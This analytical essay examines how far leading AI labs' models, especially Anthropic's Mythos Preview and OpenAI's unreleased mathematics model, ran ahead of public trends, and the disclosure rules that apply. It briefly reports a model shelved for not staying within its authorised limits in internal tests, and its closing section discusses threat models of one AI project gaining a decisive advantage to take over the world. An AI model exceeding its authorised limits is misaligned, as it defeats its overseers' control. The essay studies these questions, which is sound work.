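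Anthropic then plotted its own models over time. It used the best-scoring configuration of each model and left out any model that did not beat the previous best. Like Ho and colleagues, it fitted a line in two pieces and calculated the slope ratio. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, gives the lowest ratio, with the slope rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. Placing it at Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, gives the highest, with the slope rising from 15.7 to 67.4. The two fits imply almost the same gain by Mythos Preview, about 10.6 points over the four and a half months from Opus 4.5 and about 11.3 points over the two months from Opus 4.6. The second slope is much steeper because that fit puts the gain into less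 than half the time.

The highest ratio therefore depends heavily on the date of one announcement. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score in early June, the ratio would have been about 2.1.

The score is uncertain too, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the results for Mythos Preview varied widely. The slope ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed whole groups of benchmarks and models. Anthropic also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. It was most unsure about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller.

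### Where Anthropic's next models fell

Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. The company conceded that the new model did not match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, and that line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, which is a little under a month of progress and within the normal error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress.

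The line is less steep than the earlier slopes of about 15.6, probably in part because Anthropic had corrected a mistake. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 when it first scaled the index. This stretched the scale, but it stretched both slopes equally, so it should not have changed the slope ratios.

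The statistician also converted the scores into task lengths. METR, a research group, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AECI predicts METR's results almost perfectly for earlier models. If that relationship still holds, Opus 4.7 should manage tasks of about 19 hours and Mythos Preview tasks of about 40 hours, so a lead of a few points corresponds to a doubling in task length. METR couldn't check the 40-hour figure because its longest task takes 30 hours.

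Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.8, also scored below Mythos Preview. In May, on a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Claude Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, and Anthropic released it to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards. Anthropic rated it modestly above Mythos Preview and found a jump of about the same size above the old trend line. It concluded that its progress was "not further accelerating".

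In the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the steepest slope would have added about eleven points if it had continued, while the old slope would have added only about two. A modest gain was therefore enough to keep Anthropic the same distance above its old line. By July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. These results suggest that Anthropic's trend jumped once and then continued at about its earlier rate.

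The blogger thezvi suggested in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend because it was larger than the Opus models and could make use of its extra size, while Opus 4.7 stayed almost exactly on that trend. This explanation fits the later scores, but Anthropic has not published the sizes of its models.

### The lead over other companies' models

*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the blog Point Estimate, compares Mythos Preview with the whole field. The blogger took the benchmark scores that Anthropic had published for the model, kept those that Epoch uses, and ran them through Epoch's public code. The resulting estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead.

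The blogger then replaced a flawed programming benchmark with a better one and added a few tests that Epoch leaves out. This raised the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months. A third estimate came from converting Anthropic's own AECI score to the public scale, using the models that appear on both indexes.

| Score used | Trend used for comparison | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's models | 5 | not stated |
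| AECI, converted to the public scale | All companies' models | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Epoch's benchmarks | All companies' models | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Epoch's benchmarks with replacements | All companies' models | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

The choice of trend accounts for most of the difference between a five-month lead and a one-month lead. Even with Anthropic's private benchmarks included in the converted AECI score, the lead falls to 1.6 months when the comparison includes all developers' models. The choice of benchmarks then changes the estimate by less than a month in either direction.

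The choice of trend matters so much partly because Anthropic's public models were slightly behind the best in the field. The blogger's figures imply that the field trend stood at about 157 when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scored 155.2. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score of 157 for the next Opus, three points below an OpenAI model from six weeks earlier. Part of Anthropic's jump was therefore catching up, as with developer C in the five-developer example, but unlike C, Anthropic was already a leading company and had little catching up to do.

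The choice of dates also favours Mythos Preview. The blogger dates every other model by its public release, but Mythos Preview by its announcement. OpenAI similarly published results for its model o3 months before anyone could buy it. Dating a model later shortens its lead by the same amount. If the blogger had dated Mythos Preview to June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a score of 160.35 would have been about a month behind the trend.

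Claude's place on a general index also depends on the mix of tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher on software benchmarks, and lower on mathematics benchmarks, than their general scores would suggest. The mathematics gap was small for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An index with more software tests would therefore place Claude models higher.

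### Answers the model may have memorised

Mythos Preview's most impressive score, 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, is also its most doubtful. The benchmark has 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that check a model's answer. The best scores had barely moved for almost a year before Mythos Preview's result, which was about ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend.

In February 2026 OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some had tests that required a particular function name the problem never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem and still fail. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored ten points higher, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed ones. It could have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it more likely saw many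 of the solutions during training.

Anthropic denied that memorisation was a primary explanation for the gains. It had used an AI judge to estimate the chance that the model had memorised each solution. K. Matthew Dupree, another blogger, wrote a program showing that a judge that is sometimes wrong can make a gain from memorisation alone look genuine. The judge also gave a higher median chance of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on the older benchmark (35%), even though SWE-bench Pro's designers chose problems less likely to appear in training data. Either the newer benchmark had leaked into the training data too, or the judge was unreliable.

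Among the good-quality benchmarks, Mythos Preview did best on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead of the trend. The blogger found that dropping this benchmark would lower the general score by 0.9 points, or a little over three weeks of progress. Memorisation on this test could therefore explain only part of the two-month estimate. On other tests the lead was small or absent. The model was a little over a month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a varied set of computer tasks.

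### Getting close and finishing

Anthropic withheld the model over its cyber skill, which a general index covers poorly. One of the company's tests, CyberGym, gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software and requires it to reproduce each one. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI later used a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrowed the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost the same as Mythos Preview, and the Point Estimate blogger found Mythos Preview almost exactly on the trend.

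A harder test gave a very different result. Anthropic's researchers asked models to turn flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had already fixed, into complete working attacks. Each model made 250 attempts and earned half marks for partial control. In figures Anthropic published in May, Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 86.8%. But Opus 4.8 produced a complete attack in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

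Opus 4.8 was therefore already close in most attempts and usually failed at the end. Partial successes alone would have suggested a modest improvement, but complete attacks increased eightfold. The test is narrow because almost every success by Mythos Preview depended on the same two flaws, although it still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw the same pattern in a longer exercise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and reached 28 in its best attempt.

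Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three attempts it completed. The other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average.

As with the twenty-stage task described earlier, a small gain in reliability can be enough for a model to start completing a long task. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry, so these figures aren't estimates of any model's reliability.

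AISI warned that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones because nobody was defending them and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. It could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### AISI's earlier trends

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

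AISI's test suite was too easy to settle the question, because a model that passes the longest tasks may be slightly or far beyond them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

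AISI's results are also evidence against a lead by Anthropic alone, because models from two companies broke the trend within a few weeks of each other. METR's tests of ordinary software work showed much less change. AISI calculated from those tests that task lengths had doubled every 4.2 months, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

### Why GPT-5.5 first looked level

The Point Estimate blogger combined the available cyber tests and put Mythos Preview three weeks ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead. The upper end of the range for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months. In June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

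Epoch gave two reasons for the difference. Some of the first tests, including AISI's, used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

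Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the models differ on the 32-step attack. Even if they were equally good, their nine successes would split six to three or more unevenly over a third of the time. GPT-5.5 never completed the second simulation, which is some further evidence of a difference.

Epoch's other reason was that tests such as CyberGym were nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models were close to the highest achievable score. On CyberGym, that score is below 100% because some descriptions are too vague for any model to find the intended flaw. When a test is nearly saturated, two models can score almost the same even if one is much better. Harder benchmarks that appeared after the first comparisons showed large gaps. On ExploitBench, for example, Mythos Preview scored 9.9 out of 16 and Opus 4.8 scored 5.45.

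Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may come from people looking harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, learned of only one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's advantage was more in telling real, serious flaws from harmless ones, and the clear jump was in building working attacks.

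### Anthropic's claim that people found the advance

Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, but it gave outside reviewers more information. It acknowledges that this is its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer this account, because a gain caused by AI would have brought it closer to its own threshold.

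The published scores give limited support to the claim that AI help caused the jump. Anthropic points out that any such help would have come from Mythos Preview's weaker predecessors, so the fourfold speed-up that staff reported on individual tasks with the new model can't explain it. If the older models had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 would probably also have been well above the old trend line. The steady progress from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 also looks more like a single gain than a self-reinforcing process.

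A single discovery would produce the same pattern in the scores whether a person or an AI made it, and so would a decision to train a larger model. Outsiders can judge from the scores that the acceleration did not continue to build up, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of who found the advance. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

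### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview led on general capability for a few weeks at most. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro later in April, and Epoch scored it at 161.7, slightly above every estimate for Mythos Preview on the public scale. The differences are well within the error of these scores, so Mythos Preview may never have led by much, or may have stayed level for longer. Anthropic did not release a model as strong as Mythos Preview to the general public until June.

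Mythos Preview's lead in building cyberattacks was longer. Epoch estimated that GPT-5.5 was about four months of normal progress behind the April version, and in June it still judged Mythos Preview much better, so the lead lasted at least two calendar months. By Mantell and Stewart's figures, open-weight models in October were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about that long before. If their comparison included Mythos Preview, its lead over models that anyone can download lasted about half a year.

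These durations start from the announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks earlier, but OpenAI's staff may also have had GPT-5.5 before its release.

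## Models used inside laboratories before release

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Epoch AI and other testers can score a model only after its developer releases it or publishes results, so the best model inside a laboratory may be well ahead of the best one on any public ranking.

How far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one depends mainly on how long the company waits to release its models. Suppose its internal models improve at the public rate of 14 ECI points a year, and it releases each one after three months. Its best internal model is then about 3.5 points better than its best public one. That is more than most of the gaps between record-setting models and their nearest rivals since 2024. But a rival that improves at the same rate and also waits three months has the same 3.5-point gap between its internal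 and public models, so a long delay doesn't by itself put a company further ahead of its competitors.

### How long companies have waited

Developers seldom say when their staff began using a model. The table gives the earliest relevant date that each developer has published.

| Model | Earliest date | What happened then | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Training ended | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
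| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | OpenAI published test results | 16 April 2025 | 3.9 months |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | OpenAI announced a mathematics result | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Staff began using an early version | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only | 1.4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 August 2026 | OpenAI published results from an internal version | 3 September 2026 | At least 1.1 months |
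| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | 1 September 2026 | Agents began work on open problems | Not released by 29 November 2026 | At least 2.9 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | | Shelved in September 2026 | Unknown |

The delays aren't directly comparable, because only the GPT-4 row starts from the end of training and only the Mythos Preview row starts from the first use by staff. The date for o3 is also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* notes that the version OpenAI sold in April did worse on ARC Prize's puzzles than the version tested in December. The Olympiad model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI called it experimental, and outsiders can't tell which later product, if any, came from it.

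The delay for GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly longer than the table shows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results by an internal version of the model. Willison (2026) dates the announcement to 1 August in a blog post of the same title. By then, people at OpenAI had turned the model's arguments into manuscripts of nearly 250 pages.

These dates don't show that delays are getting longer. GPT-4 has the longest known delay, though the open-ended cases could still exceed it. But models now improve more in a month than they did in 2022. GPT-4's seven-month delay equaled about 3.5 to 5 ECI points of progress at the pace of the time, while three months equals 3.5 points today. Companies also now release their strongest models in stages. The public didn't get a model as strong as Mythos Preview until June, three and a half months after Anthropic's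 staff began using Mythos Preview.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model is the best-documented case of a strong model that no public index has scored. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training it on 28 August, six days before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so a stronger model was already in training when Astra became the best public model on the index.

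The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer to any of four versions of the problem, A to D. A and B say the flow stays smooth, and C and D say it can break down. In C, a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. Quanta Magazine gives gravity and a propeller as examples of forces that mathematicians model this way.

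On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's seven problems. It set groups of AI agents, copies of the new model that could run code and exchange messages, to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used its coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available. Within 88 hours of the first agents starting, a group of about 10,000 had proved version C. OpenAI says the proof also covers D.

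The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that these would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. Few customers would spend that much on one question, so part of the apparent lead comes from the number of agents used.

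Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were also close. They had spent nearly a year on related problems with Claude and Codex, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when a force acts on the fluid. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first with that result. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he never got a clear answer. OpenAI says nobody looked at the pair's data, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that an OpenAI researcher also denied trying to keep Alpöge off a joint paper, as Buckmaster had claimed he did.

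The model's lead is harder to judge because two experts using public models had solved a related problem, although they took about a year and OpenAI took days.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof. The method was much simpler than the one used for that proof. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. These results are therefore better evidence of what the model itself can do than the Navier–Stokes proof is.

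OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one of them, the model succeeded on about 9%. But a family can cover several problems, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Because some of the questions are so specialised, other mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If so, the success rate is weak evidence of how the model would do on problems chosen by people.

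The manuscripts include claimed results on famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the work on the Riemann function did not follow the standard procedure and that a person edited its text.

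### What the checks have found

*Lean* is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This check doesn't show whether the statement in the code is the intended one or whether the result is new. The table lists the main results claimed for OpenAI's unreleased models and how far others had checked them by early December. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October and November results, so a different one may have produced them.

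| Claim | Published | Proof checked in Lean | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | 8 September | Yes | The code and the written proof differ |
| 372 families of results | 6 October | About 42% of main results | OpenAI withdrew 3 manuscripts and revised 14 |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | 26 October | Partly | Experts are studying the text |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Yes | Three specialists are checking it |
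| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Yes, code released in November | Committee accepts it; a critic disputes what it proves |
| Exact limit on the speed of matrix multiplication | 24 November | Partly | No independent confirmation |

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error in a proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority. Only seventeen of the 722 papers have been corrected or withdrawn, but few people have had time to read the rest closely.

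A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports complaints at a Royal Society meeting in October that the companies were publishing almost unreadable papers and hiding the details of others.

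OpenAI claimed to have proved half of the Clay problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four basic forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and that it has a property called a mass gap, and OpenAI claimed only existence. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists, who accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists published about a million lines of code but withheld the written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties.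 He disputes the importance of the result, not the logic of the code.

The Lean code for the matrix result also proves less than the paper does. The Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the code covers calculations without division, while the paper allows division. The Kakeya proof also came with only a partial check, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that two of the people checking its disproof helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.

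Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found an unannounced result inside the matrix paper. One step of the proof appears to show that any general circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs a number of components that grows faster than the list. Researchers had tried to prove a limit of this kind for such circuits since the early 1970s without success, and the new proof still needs checking. Zamir told reporters it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, so even the developer may not know everything its model has found.

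### How far ahead the model was

The ECI did not reflect any of this. Astra was close to the trend line in September, and the mathematics model had no score. OpenAI says it turned to open problems partly because the model had saturated its existing mathematics tests, so a published score on those tests might have shown only a small gain.

The most direct comparison is with Astra, which produced ten notable results before its release, while the newer model produced 372 about two months later. These counts can't be converted into months of progress. OpenAI didn't say how many problems Astra had attempted, and Scientific American reported that two of Astra's most exciting results used recent ideas by other mathematicians without citing them. OpenAI says the new model also did unusually well on benchmarks outside mathematics, but it has published too little to show whether the jump was general.

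OpenAI's lead over rival companies is even less clear. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced mathematical advances by AI. Their unreleased models may have been as good as OpenAI's, or much worse.

By the end of November, the lead over the public had lasted at least three months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but Infobae still described the mathematics model as unreleased on 29 November. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the next generation of models as something to look forward to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼：下一代 AI 模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”* (2026).

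### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI kept using the base model for training. A base model is the network after its first long period of learning from text, and developers train it further to make a product.

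OpenAI's customers had little reason to notice a gap, because OpenAI lists two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Developer B in the five-developer example also releases smaller models while holding one back. It does so to hide an advance, whereas OpenAI's reported reason was safety. In both cases, an outsider who follows only releases sees a company moving at its usual pace, while its researchers can still learn from the model it held back.

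### Why companies publish and why they wait

A company that sells access to its models loses revenue every month it keeps the best one to itself. It also needs investors and good researchers, and a famous mathematical result may attract both. Woit sees OpenAI's valuation of more than $1 trillion as a motive for overstating the Yang–Mills result. Competition adds pressure, because learning that something is possible can start a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes because it had heard that somebody else might have solved it.

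A company can gain some of this attention by publishing results without selling the model. OpenAI did so in 2025 with its Olympiad model, and in February 2026 with an internal model that attempted ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes that attempt. OpenAI did the same in May, with the disproof of a conjecture about distances between points, and in August with Astra. It can therefore win mathematical prestige while its rivals have no model to test or copy.

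Safety rules and security concerns can delay releases, especially of the strongest models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 from June until 9 July at the US government's request. Chinese officials also discussed restricting foreign access to their companies' best models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cyber risk and "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, but still released it with more monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

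Serving a large model also takes chips that the company could use for research. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that retiring old models frees computing power for newer ones. A company short of chips may therefore delay a release even when it has no safety concern. It may also prefer to keep the model private if its staff can use it to improve the next one. Christiano conceded that people inside a private project can watch progress that outsiders see only as a jump.

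### What outsiders can find out

Most public information about internal models comes from their developers. A system card usually appears on the day of release, and even the one for Mythos Preview came six weeks after staff began using the model. Journalists and mathematicians can add to this information, as Zamir and Williams did, but only if the company publishes something for them to examine.

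Outside pressure can improve what companies disclose. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing used. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI then published the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing used. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model.

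Government testers sometimes see models before release. AISI, for example, tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Such tests can warn a government before the public knows what a model can do, but they rely on the company's cooperation and usually cover only specific dangers, such as cyberattacks.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the Indian news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could learn about a model while its developer was still training it and compare its scores with the company's public scores. Both commitments are voluntary, and their value to the public depends on whether the evaluators may publish what they find.

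California imposes the most direct legal duty concerning internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest rules cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

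The act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore have a large lead in mathematics and never have to mention it. The public can't request the summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public-records law. The act protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

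New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so officials may hear of a large model before its release. But most of the duties start when a company puts a model on the EU market. The act's introductory text exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research could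 argue that this exemption applies.

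## What happens to a lead when everyone speeds up

A company that uses its best model for its own research may start to progress faster than its rivals. The rivals will probably speed up too once they have similarly strong models. Whether the company's lead then grows or shrinks depends on how one measures it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, dropped a key step in his argument about such leads when he noticed this.

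A *decisive strategic advantage* is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world, though the holder might never try, or might try and fail. Many people who expected a "soft takeoff", meaning gradual progress, thought that no AI project would gain such an advantage because others would always be close behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed gradual progress but disagreed. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world.

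### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo began with wars between states. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. Using the Elo scale from chess, he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which gives it roughly a 90% chance of winning. But no state ever got thirty years ahead of all its contemporaries.

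Thirty years of progress takes three years at ten times the speed, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might give an AI project the same advantage that a thirty-year lead would have given an industrial state. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

A reader objected that the Germany of 1939 relied on fuel and steel that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. The reader also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons about thirty years ahead of its opponents' and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have taken western Europe before its supplies ran out. The examples cast doubt on thirty years as a general threshold. They matter less for how the threshold scales with the pace of progress,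 since any threshold in years should shrink if progress speeds up.

### How a project gets ahead by keeping secrets

Critics had told Kokotajlo that one project could pull ahead of everyone only by producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project publishes its ideas or keeps them private, and can use its own ideas as well as all public ones. Suppose ten projects each find ten ideas a year and nine of them publish everything. The tenth publishes nothing, so it has 100 new ideas to use while its rivals have 90, even though the others together found nine times as many as it did. If having more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, its lead keeps growing.

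The model depends on the leading developer keeping its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present pace, because people would still work in the same kinds of institutions and use much the same networks. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb even with spies inside the project. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machines to itself, but he thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company. He also expected investors to remain patient, noting that DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

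Christiano doubted that investors could be patient enough. A project needs chips, energy and other people's technology, and it pays for them by selling something. In a fast-growing economy, a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with competitors that sold products. Kokotajlo accepted that its lead would then shrink, though he thought a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do this with their models, but it protects their methods only partly, as the quick arrival of rivals to o1 showed.

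In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At the speeds he had assumed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so he must have expected progress to have sped up further by then.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

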